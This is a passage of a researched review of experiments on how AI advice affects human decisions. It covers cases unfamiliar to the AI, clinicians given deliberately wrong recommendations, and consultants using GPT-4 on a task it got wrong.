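The AI's errors are also rarer in most of these experiments than they might be on cases unlike its training data. Researchers usually train the AI on one part of a dataset and test people on cases from the rest, a practice that Liu, Lai and Tan criticised in 2021. For one of the ten datasets, researchers trained a model on 80% of a collection of real and fake hotel reviews and gave participants reviews from the other 20%. For another, they trained a model to predict rearrest on 70% of a set of Pennsylvania sentencing records, and participants judged offenders from the same state's records.

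Another 65 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis come from experiments in which researchers simulated the AI. The researchers could choose the AI's errors, so these may not resemble the errors a trained model makes on unfamiliar cases.

A reviewer raised a related objection to an early draft of the meta-analysis, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The reviewer argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work largely to catch rare errors and failures on unusual cases, which average performance does not capture. In response, Vaccaro and colleagues added the comparison with people alone and recommended measures that give more weight to rare, serious errors. They did not record whether each experiment's test cases resembled the AI's training data, so their results cannot show how the gain of 0.64 changes on unfamiliar cases.

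## Experiments with cases unlike the AI's training data

Experimenters studying people's decisions on unfamiliar cases have to know which cases an AI did not learn from. The surest way is to train a small AI and leave one kind of case out of its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) did this with the records of criminal defendants in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They trained an AI only on defendants aged 25 or over, then had participants judge older and younger defendants with its help. They expected people to judge the younger defendants better than the AI would, and so to catch more of its mistakes.

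### Creating unfamiliar cases

Liu and colleagues looked for an attribute to split the records by. It had to make sense to a person, which ruled out the number of punctuation marks in a text, for example. The AI's accuracy also had to differ between the resulting groups, and they rejected gender because the difference was only 1 point. Finally, the attribute's values had to be well spread out, which ruled out the number of prior arrests because too many defendants had the same number.

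The researchers chose to divide the defendants by age. They sorted them from youngest to oldest into ten groups of equal size, tried several ways of splitting the groups into familiar and unfamiliar, and kept the split that lowered the AI's accuracy the most. They trained the AI on 70% of the familiar records, used another 10% to adjust its settings, and took the familiar test cases from the remaining 20%. The unfamiliar test cases came from the groups left out of training. The researchers then drew the sample for their participants five times and kept the draw with the largest drop in accuracy. These choices make it easier to see whether people behave differently when an AI gets worse, but they exaggerate how much worse it gets on a typical unfamiliar group.

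Other researchers add altered cases to ordinary ones. *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (2021) describes an experiment that used 9,000 ordinary test images and 1,000 with a shift, such as more glasses, smiles and neckties. Participants had 10 to 20 minutes with visual tools to name up to five things that had changed. Their task was much easier than the nurse's, because they knew there was a shift to look for and could examine the whole collection. A nurse sees one patient at a time and may have no reason to suspect a shift.

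Experimenters can also give an AI something it has no category for, such as showing an airplane to a classifier of cats and dogs. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, by Harris, Capiola and colleagues, used items that the model had not learned to classify. Task performance fell when the model flagged these items with low confidence, so correctly signaling low confidence does not guarantee a good decision. Experimenters can also use single unusual cases, as DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues did with outliers in *Warnings and Endorsements* and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018).

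Real shifts are usually messier than these because several things change at once. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Its developers collect recordings in hospitals, but the public uses phone microphones. The people probably differ too, since most users of a phone app are not in hospital. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) points out that two hospitals can also differ both in their patients and in how they treat them.

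Researchers can approximate such shifts more closely by testing a model on a dataset that someone else collected. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) did this with publicly available health models for images, sound and movement, and the models failed on the unseen data. Its online user study asked participants how much they trusted a prediction and whether they would act on it. We cannot tell from those answers whether people who saw the predictions made more accurate decisions than people who didn't.

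### Three prediction tasks

Liu and colleagues included people who worked without the AI, and ran the same experiment on three tasks. In the first, ICPSR, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In the second, COMPAS, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For both tasks, participants and the AI received the same seven facts about each defendant, such as age, race and criminal history. In the third, BIOS, participants read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The unfamiliar cases were defendants under 25 in ICPSR, defendants under 26 in COMPAS, and biographies shorter than 281 characters in BIOS.

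The researchers recruited 1,296 participants for each task through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and randomly assigned them to six groups of 216. Each person worked through a few training examples and then judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help from the AI at any stage. Two groups trained with *static* explanations, which showed the AI's prediction and coloured the features behind it. One of these groups kept that help for the 20 cases, and the other judged them without help. The remaining three groups trained with *interactive* explanations, which let them change a case and see how the prediction changed. One of these groups then judged the cases with interactive help, one with static help and one with none.

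The table shows the accuracy of people in the group without any help, and of the AI alone on the cases that group judged.

| | Familiar: people alone | Familiar: AI alone | Unfamiliar: people alone | Unfamiliar: AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In the two defendant tasks, Liu and colleagues chose equal numbers of defendants with each outcome, so guessing would be right half the time. Both people and the AI did only slightly better than that on young defendants. Short biographies also lowered the AI's accuracy, but people found them easier than long ones. A case unfamiliar to an AI can therefore be harder or easier than usual for a person.

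On familiar cases, all six groups did worse than the AI in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, they still did worse in BIOS, but some groups did slightly better than the AI in the defendant tasks. Chance could explain those differences, so the experiment found no synergy.

The groups came closer to the AI on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues see promise in this for human-AI teams, but acknowledge that the AI's own decline could explain it. The results for people working alone support that explanation. In ICPSR, they were 7.5 points behind the AI on familiar cases and 0.9 points ahead on unfamiliar ones, even though they received no AI advice. Their accuracy fell by 5 points, while the AI's fell by 13.4.

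### Agreement with wrong predictions

Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how often participants gave the same answer as the AI. In the defendant tasks, agreement was generally about 10 points lower on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Participants also agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was under 25 in all six ICPSR groups and three of the six COMPAS groups.

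This seems to contradict the idea that people are most likely to follow an AI's wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants recognised the AI's mistakes more easily on these cases. But the same drop appeared among ICPSR participants who never saw a prediction, and two of the three COMPAS groups judged the cases without predictions on the screen. Those participants could not have been recognising the AI's mistakes on those cases, and their own answers just happened to match its errors less often when the defendants were young.

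This still matters for a team, because a person whose errors differ from the AI's has more chances to correct it. To do so, the person has to keep their own answer when the AI is wrong, and seeing the prediction made this less likely. In ICPSR, people without help agreed with fewer of the AI's wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases than people in any of the three groups that saw the predictions. In COMPAS, they agreed with fewer than people in two of those groups did, and in BIOS, the groups that didn't see predictions again agreed with fewer wrong ones. In all three tasks, then, the AI's advice led people to make some errors on unfamiliar cases that they would otherwise have avoided.

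The biographies gave different results in other respects. Participants agreed with the AI more often on the unfamiliar, short biographies than on the long ones, but by less than 4 points. The increase came mainly from correct predictions, while agreement with wrong ones stayed about the same in most groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that a long text makes people confident enough to overrule a correct AI, and that a short one leaves them more dependent on it. But participants who had no AI to depend on were more accurate on the short biographies and also matched the AI's correct answers more often, which does not fit this explanation well.

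The participants may not have known that some cases were unfamiliar to the AI. Liu and colleagues contrast their experiment with *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), which examined how people rely on a model under covariate shift when they know about the shift.

When people get little feedback on an AI's accuracy, they judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about, according to *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021). This rule can fail on an unfamiliar case if the same cue misleads both the person and the AI.

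### The team against people alone

The advice led people into errors on unfamiliar cases but did not measurably lower their overall accuracy. In BIOS, two of the three groups that saw predictions were more accurate on unfamiliar biographies than people without help. The third group, which trained with interactive explanations and then saw static ones, did not clearly differ from people alone. In both defendant tasks, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the six groups, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. Presumably, correct predictions helped people about as much as wrong ones hurt them.

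A large loss was unlikely under the switching formula because the AI was never much less accurate than people alone. On unfamiliar cases, it was 0.9 points less accurate in ICPSR, 1.6 points more accurate in COMPAS and 8.2 points more accurate in BIOS. A person who switched in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who was right, would lose about half a point in ICPSR and gain about 1 point in COMPAS and 5 points in BIOS. The same person lost 24 points in the invented example, where the AI was 40 points less accurate than the person.

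The experiment could not have detected a half-point loss either, because with 216 people judging ten cases each, chance alone can easily produce a difference of about 3 points between two groups. For the defendant tasks, it therefore shows that advice from an AI about as accurate as the person does little overall harm or good. It does not show what happens when an unfamiliar case makes the AI much less accurate than its user, which is when the formula predicts a serious loss.

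On familiar ICPSR cases, the AI was 7.5 points more accurate than people, but its advice produced no clear gain. One reason may be that people already agreed with the AI on most of these cases. Participants tended to agree with its wrong predictions at least as often as with its right ones. If that was also true of people working alone, their 60.9% accuracy implies that they gave the same answer as the AI on about 80% of these cases, so its advice could have changed only about one decision in five.

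Everyone who saw a prediction also saw an explanation of it and had five or six training examples, while people working alone had two. Any difference in accuracy between them could therefore come from the prediction, the explanation or the extra practice.

### Interactive explanations

Liu and colleagues hoped that interactive explanations would help people find flaws in the AI's reasoning. In the defendant tasks, participants could adjust a defendant's age with a slider, or change the number of previous arrests, and see whether the prediction changed. With a biography, they could delete any word and check the prediction again. They could also see how much weight the AI gave to each feature or word.

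Interactive explanations did not make people more accurate than static ones did, on familiar or unfamiliar cases, and they did not reduce over-reliance. On unfamiliar ICPSR cases, the group with interactive help throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often of the six groups, though not significantly more often than people with static help. Participants in the defendant tasks were still more likely to call the AI's help useful when it was interactive. Those with interactive explanations also spent longer on the task, a median of 12 minutes compared with 7 for the groups without them.

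The features that participants chose as most important to their decisions may help explain this. In ICPSR, the best predictors were earlier failures to appear, prior arrests and prior convictions. People who had used the interactive version chose age and type of offence more often than the others, and prior convictions less often. In COMPAS, they chose race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that the tool reinforced people's existing biases, though they call this evidence preliminary.

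Even an accurate explanation can lead someone to reject good advice. In a pilot study with 15 students, one participant saw that the AI treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would comply with release terms, and thought it should be a sign that the defendant would violate them. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may behave more carefully because the consequences of a violation are worse. A participant who does not think of this may wrongly conclude that the AI has made a mistake.

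The explanations also didn't show which cases were unfamiliar to the AI. Someone who moved the age slider to 19 would see a new prediction, but not that the training data included no one under 25. Liu and colleagues propose that future designs show how similar a case is to the training data, which would be a case alert.

### Experts and current AI systems

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers are poor substitutes for judges, but note that judges also find these predictions difficult. The more important difference here is that experts may be far more accurate than the AI on unfamiliar cases, so they could lose more by following it. Suppose a clinician would be right on 80% of unfamiliar patients and an AI on 55%, the score of the study's AI on young ICPSR defendants. If the clinician switched to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements, whether or not the AI was right, accuracy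 would fall by 15 points. A clinician might also switch less often or be better at telling when the AI is wrong, and results from people who score 55.9% alone can't show whether that would outweigh the larger potential loss.

Expertise in the technology, as opposed to the task, may offer little protection against AI errors. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) studied 175 adults and found that they trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually get right. People who knew a lot about machine learning did so too.

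Liu and colleagues used a linear model, which adds up a fixed weight for each feature or word, in all three tasks. They chose it partly because its predictions are easier to explain, and they expect people to have more trouble making sense of complex models. A current system could lose more or less accuracy than theirs on an unfamiliar group, so we can't assume the drops they measured would be the same size today.

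The method is also hard to apply to large language models. An experimenter can easily leave everyone under 25 out of a linear model's training data, but can't do this with a model that a company has already trained on a vast collection of text. Outside researchers often cannot find out what that text included. They can test the model on records created after its training ended, but a new record may still closely resemble thousands of old ones and so be in-distribution.

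## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

Clinicians who are good at a task can lose more accuracy to an AI's mistakes than the crowdworkers who judged young defendants. Several research teams have measured this loss by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. They choose cases with known answers, attach a correct or incorrect recommendation to each, and compare the clinicians' decisions with decisions made without advice.

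### Setting the error rate by hand

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, used this design with 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden. Participants saw 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and diagnosed each as a normal eardrum, an acute infection, or fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with an AI's probabilities for the three diagnoses. Participants didn't know that one of the researchers had made these probabilities up. The highest probability went to the right diagnosis on 18 photographs and to a wrong one on 3.

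| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| 18 photographs with right advice | 67% | 83% |
| 3 photographs with wrong advice | 41% | 25% |
| All 21 photographs | 64% | 75% |

Right advice raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 16. The overall gain of 11 points therefore depends on the researchers' decision to make six in seven recommendations right. If clinicians responded in the same way to a worse AI, its advice would stop improving their overall accuracy once half of it was wrong. That threshold may be nearer 40%, because the paper's count of individual decisions puts accuracy at 78% rather than 83% with right advice, and at 70% rather than 75% overall. Accuracy with wrong advice is the same in both sets of figures.

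An experiment like this can isolate the effect of a wrong recommendation, but it can't show how often a hospital's AI would make one. The effect might also change with the error rate, since people who notice many mistakes may start to doubt the advice.

The effect of wrong advice also depends on which cases receive it. The three photographs with wrong advice were already difficult, and participants got only 41% of them right without advice. If the wrong advice had been on easier photographs, there would have been more correct answers for it to overturn.

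### Nursing students and misleading predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods found such failures when they tested a patient-monitoring tool like the one on the imaginary nurse's dashboard. Their participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, annotations marking the relevant data, both, or neither.

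Participants did well if they were more concerned about patients who had an emergency than about those who did not. The researchers measured how much the AI widened or narrowed this gap in concern. Suppose nurses without the AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of 3 points. If their performance improves by 50% with the AI, the gap grows to 4.5. If it falls by 100%, they are equally concerned about both groups, and if it falls by more than 100%, they are more concerned about the patients without an emergency.

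Morey, Rayo and Woods report in AI Frontiers that, compared with working without the AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. In the invented example, the 3-point gap would grow to between 4.6 and 5 points with the most accurate predictions. With the most misleading ones, it would shrink almost to zero or reverse, with safe patients rated up to 0.6 points higher than emergencies.

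The losses were this large partly because the AI did poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily alone. In the switching formula, these are cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right. Follow-up analyses also suggested that participants did not reliably recognise the AI's wrong predictions.

The annotations did little to prevent this. When shown alone, they helped and harmed participants in much the same pattern as the predictions, but less strongly. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, and performance fell sharply even when the extra data did not support the AI's conclusion. Rayo thinks the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations.

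The percentages are for the best and worst predictions, so a hospital can't use them to judge whether the tool would help or harm its nurses over a whole shift. They also depend on how well participants did without the AI, because the same change in ratings is a larger percentage of a small gap than of a large one. Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, so the results mostly describe students.

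### Biased predictions in hospital cases

Practising clinicians can be misled too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They showed AI predictions with explanations to 226 clinicians and predictions alone to 231, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Two of the cases came without AI predictions, to measure how accurate the clinicians were alone (HealthDay, 2023).

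Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not prevent the harm. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that researchers still have a lot to do to develop explanations that clinicians can understand.

If both effects carried over to a hospital, its clinicians would do worse with the AI than without it when more than about 28% of their cases came with biased predictions. That could happen on one ward even if the AI did well across the hospital, because a systematic bias affects the same kind of patient every time.

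### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment of this kind, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), found a much larger difference, but it was between accuracy with correct suggestions and accuracy with wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%.

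The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists is between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice, so it includes the benefit of good suggestions as well as the harm of bad ones. It also includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms. In the eardrum experiment, participants were right on 83% of photographs with right advice and 25% with wrong advice, a gap of 58 points, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy by only 16 points compared with no advice.

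The figures imply that the least experienced radiologists were right on about 62% of the 40 mammograms and the most experienced on about 71%. A radiologist who copied every AI suggestion would have been right on 70%. The least experienced group therefore did worse than the AI, but without a measure of their unaided accuracy, we can't tell whether they did worse than they would have alone.

A smaller experiment by Taib and colleagues (2026), which Sánchez also describes, did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader detected 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The wrong advice in these cases was a missing mark, much like the "low risk" label that led the imaginary nurse to move on. Eye tracking showed that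 the readers looked at the images differently only when the AI's marks were wrong.

Sánchez warns that both experiments used far more errors than radiologists would see in practice, so they show that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how much harm it does in routine work. In actual screening programmes, AI assistance has generally increased the number of cancers found.

The harm may also have little to do with AI itself. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), also in the review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

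Wrong advice can affect treatment without changing the diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiologists in training gave each breast image a standard score and then recommended what to do next. Wrong risk estimates from an AI did not significantly lower the accuracy of the scores but made the recommendations significantly worse, so measuring only the scores would have missed most of the harm. When trainees scored an image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. The opposite, a wrong score with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

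Radiologists can also fail to benefit from an AI because they give its predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. This happened in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists also counted shared evidence twice. On average, they did no better with the predictions than without them. The same person may make both mistakes, clinging to their own view when the AI disagrees and becoming too certain when it agrees. A warning against trusting the AI would address neither mistake, and could lead radiologists to give it even less weight.

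### Endoscopists who judged the AI's reliability

Some clinicians respond more to good advice than to bad. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) tested 21 endoscopists from five countries on 504 videos of growths found during real colonoscopies. The endoscopists decided whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. They judged every video twice, first without advice and then, at least two weeks later, with the output of a commercial AI on the screen. The researchers did not plant any errors, so all the wrong advice was the AI's own mistakes.

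Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. Correct advice from the AI multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice multiplied them by 0.54. If an endoscopist would diagnose 70% of growths correctly without advice, that figure would rise to about 89% with correct advice and fall to about 56% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy here too, but the AI was right often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses.

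The endoscopists could partly tell how much to trust the AI, because its output changed as the video played. A steady label suggested high confidence, and one that kept disappearing suggested low confidence. The AI was right 91% of the time when endoscopists thought its confidence was very high, compared with 67% when they thought it was very low. Endoscopists who had disagreed with the AI on the first viewing adopted its answer 89% of the time when it seemed very confident and 28% of the time when it seemed very unsure. They were less likely to change their minds when they had been very confident themselves.

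Experimenters who invent wrong advice may leave out such signs of hesitation, which would make the advice harder to reject than a real system's mistakes. But these signs help only if they appear in the cases the AI gets wrong. The classifier of cats and dogs showed that an AI can give a confident answer about something unlike anything it was trained on, and the endoscopists' strategy would then lead them to trust it most when they should not. Reverberi and colleagues recorded the videos with the same AI device during an ordinary clinical study, so their results provide little evidence of how endoscopists would cope with cases unlike the ones it was built for.

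Whether the endoscopists achieved synergy depends on how one scores the AI when it gives no clear answer. Among growths for which endoscopists saw a clear answer from the AI, the AI was right on 84.9%, which is better than the team's 80.2%. The AI's accuracy falls to 72.9% if unclear answers count as errors, which is the fairer comparison because the researchers counted the endoscopists' own "uncertain" answers as wrong. When a computer program interpreted the AI's output, with unclear answers still counted as errors, the AI's accuracy was 79.3%, only 0.9 percentage points below the team's. The finding of augmentation does not depend on how the AI's unclear answers are scored.

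### Gains in diagnosing skin lesions

Clinicians also tend to diagnose skin lesions from photographs more accurately with AI. Tschandl and colleagues found in 2020 that clinicians supported by an AI were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone, according to *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*. *Man, Machine, or Both?* adds that the least experienced clinicians gained the most.

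In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians sorted images of lesions into seven classes, with and without probabilities from an AI called PanDerm. Their average accuracy was 69% without the AI and 80% with it, about the same as the AI's 81% alone. Despite this average gain, their accuracy may have fallen on the images that the AI got wrong.

AI assistance can help clinicians detect more cancers but also lead them to raise more false alarms. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI assistance raised the share of cancers that generalists detected from 64.6% to 92.5%, but lowered the share of harmless lesions they correctly identified by 6.3 percentage points. If 20 of every 1,000 lesions they examined were cancers, generalists using the AI would find about 6 more cancers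 and raise about 62 more false alarms, so they would make more errors overall than they would alone. Many doctors and patients would accept that trade-off, because missing a cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Whether clinicians do "worse" with an AI can therefore depend on how common the disease is and how much each kind of error matters.

These experiments probably make the AI look better than it would in a clinic. *Man, Machine, or Both?* points out that researchers select and crop the images beforehand, while a doctor may face poor lighting or a lesion that looks nothing like the training data. Public collections of skin images also contain too few pictures of darker skin, and diagnostic accuracy is lower on those pictures. The AI could therefore make more errors in a clinic with many dark-skinned patients than it did in these experiments.

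### Whether experience protects clinicians

Hospitals could limit the harm from an AI's mistakes by giving it only to experienced clinicians, if those clinicians could reliably spot the mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues found some support for this, since very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a sharper difference among nine readers of brain scans. When an AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers became much less likely to call the scan unremarkable, while very experienced readers called just as many scans unremarkable as before. But the study had only 30 ratings at each level of experience, too few to establish that experts are immune.

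The table compares these results with the eardrum experiment. The first row measures the drop from accuracy with correct advice, while the other two measure it from accuracy with no advice, so the drops are not comparable across all three rows.

| | Change measured | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Correct ratings, right advice to wrong advice | 79.7% to 19.8% | 82.3% to 45.5% |
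| Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | Correct diagnoses, no advice to wrong advice | 35% to 17% | 56% to 36% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Scans called unremarkable, no advice to false alarm | 63.3% to 23.3% | 63.3% to 63.3% |

In a study by Hedman and colleagues, the accuracy of the most experienced doctors, those with at least 11 years of clinical work, fell by 20 points when the AI's advice was wrong, slightly more than the 18 points that medical students lost. The researchers nevertheless write that wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors. They looked at the answers that participants had right at first and the AI then contradicted, and divided the number that participants gave up by the number they kept. They treated a ratio above 1 as evidence that the AI misled people. The most experienced doctors had a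 ratio of 0.9, which means they gave up about 47% of these answers. The students had a ratio of 1.4, or about 58%.

Experience made these doctors somewhat less likely to switch to a wrong answer, but it also meant they had more correct answers to switch from. On the three photographs with wrong advice, they had been right 56% of the time without help, compared with 35% for the students. In the switching formula, the lower switching rate and the larger share of cases where the AI was wrong and the person right roughly cancelled out. The difference between the losses of 18 and 20 points is too small to mean anything, because the most experienced group had only 34 members and judged three such photographs each.

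Wrong advice lowered the odds of a correct diagnosis more for expert endoscopists (multiplying them by 0.45) than for non-experts (0.63). Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts were being cautious, because they were especially willing to accept the AI's advice when it wrongly called a harmless growth an adenoma. Removing a harmless growth is usually a smaller mistake than leaving an adenoma in place. If this explanation is right, some of the experts' lost accuracy came from a sensible preference for the less serious error, not from failing to notice that the AI was wrong.

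Experts often gain less from good advice as well. With PanDerm, accuracy rose by 17% for the least competent clinicians and 6% for the most competent. Among the endoscopists, AI assistance multiplied the overall odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.61 for non-experts and 1.15 for experts. In the eardrum experiment, however, correct advice helped the most experienced doctors about as much as the students.

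When experts gain less than novices from correct advice but lose as much from wrong advice, they need a more reliable AI to benefit. Suppose correct advice raises a novice's accuracy by 17 percentage points and an expert's by 6, and wrong advice lowers either's by 20. The novice is then more accurate with the AI than alone if it is wrong on fewer than 46% of cases, but the expert is only if it is wrong on fewer than 23%. An AI with an error rate between those two figures could help a hospital's trainees while making its specialists less accurate.

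## Experiments with language models and their users

The AI systems in most of the experiments with clinicians did a single job, such as classifying bowel growths or skin lesions. Large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, answer questions on almost any subject, so users have to judge for each task whether the model does it well.

### Why the boundary is hard to see

A hospital can at least ask which patients' records were used to train a model that predicts deterioration. Companies often do not disclose what text a language model was trained on, so users can seldom tell whether a question is in-distribution. Researchers have the same problem with their test questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 1,886 questions. They relied heavily on public datasets and acknowledge that the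 model may have seen the questions in training.

The difficulty of a task for people is also a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that language models able to speak dozens of languages have failed to count the letters in a common word, which a person who spoke that many languages could surely do. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do as a "jagged technological frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it, even when they belong to the same piece of work.

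Xu and colleagues found that people and GPT-5-mini made different mistakes. On factual questions, people did well when a single search was enough, while the model did well when the answer took several linked steps. In one test of deception, people detected attempts at manipulation, while the model detected technical threats.

Users can tell little from the writing itself about whether an answer is correct. A colleague who doesn't understand a question may hesitate or write something muddled, but a language model can state a false answer as clearly as a true one.

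Anthis and colleagues tested whether people become especially wary of an AI tool that fails at something simple. They had 577 US adults watch a tool attempt ten diagrams of varying complexity. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, knowing that they would earn 50 cents each time it succeeded.

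The average bid was 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that chance could explain. Bids fell less steeply than the tool's success rate. Someone who expected that rate to continue and cared only about average winnings would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and some may have doubted that they could do it well.

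The experiment measured how willing people were to use a tool, not how accurate their decisions were when they used it. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the important factor may be how clearly users can see where a tool fails. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but it doesn't confuse people because everyone knows this.

### Consultants with GPT-4

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how much people's work can suffer when they misjudge which tasks AI does well. They studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level, and used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. They randomly assigned each consultant to one of two kinds of work.

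Half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, from brainstorming to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these tasks well from simple instructions. The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers wanted this case to be one that consultants would solve and GPT-4 would not. It included a spreadsheet that looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. When given all the material and the instructions, GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion.

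Within each half, one group of consultants worked without AI, one with GPT-4, and one with GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to use it effectively. The best performers were mentioned to their supervisors, which could affect their bonuses.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
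| Brand case: coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 did worse than consultants alone, whether or not they also had the training. If GPT-4 always suggested the wrong brand, its users without the training gave up an estimated one in six of the correct answers they would have reached by themselves, and those with the training gave up nearly three in ten.

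The training improved the consultants' work on the shoe tasks. The further drop on the brand case, from 71% to 60%, is less certain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. If the drop is real, learning to get more out of a model may also have made the consultants more willing to use it where they should not. The trained consultants finished about five minutes sooner than those who had GPT-4 without the training.

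GPT-4 also made wrong answers more convincing. Graders who did not know the correct brand scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3. Those with GPT-4 scored about 1.8 points higher, or 1.4 higher if they had also received the training. Wrong answers written with GPT-4 therefore scored around 7, compared with 6.0 for correct answers from consultants who worked alone. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would often have preferred the wrong ones. The comparison rests on only 105 wrong answers, about 20 of them from the group without AI.

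The experiment shows that skilled people working in their own field could become less accurate when they used a language model, and that many did not notice. Because the researchers chose one case that they knew GPT-4 got wrong, the experiment can't show how often consultants would meet such a case in their work, or whether a newer model would fail on this one.

Skill does not reliably predict who does worse with AI assistance. In a law-exam experiment by Choi and Schwarcz, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues discuss, weaker students did much better with AI assistance and stronger students did worse. Otis and colleagues found the reverse among small-business owners in Kenya, where stronger performers benefited from AI advice and weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed it.

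### Physicians given planted errors

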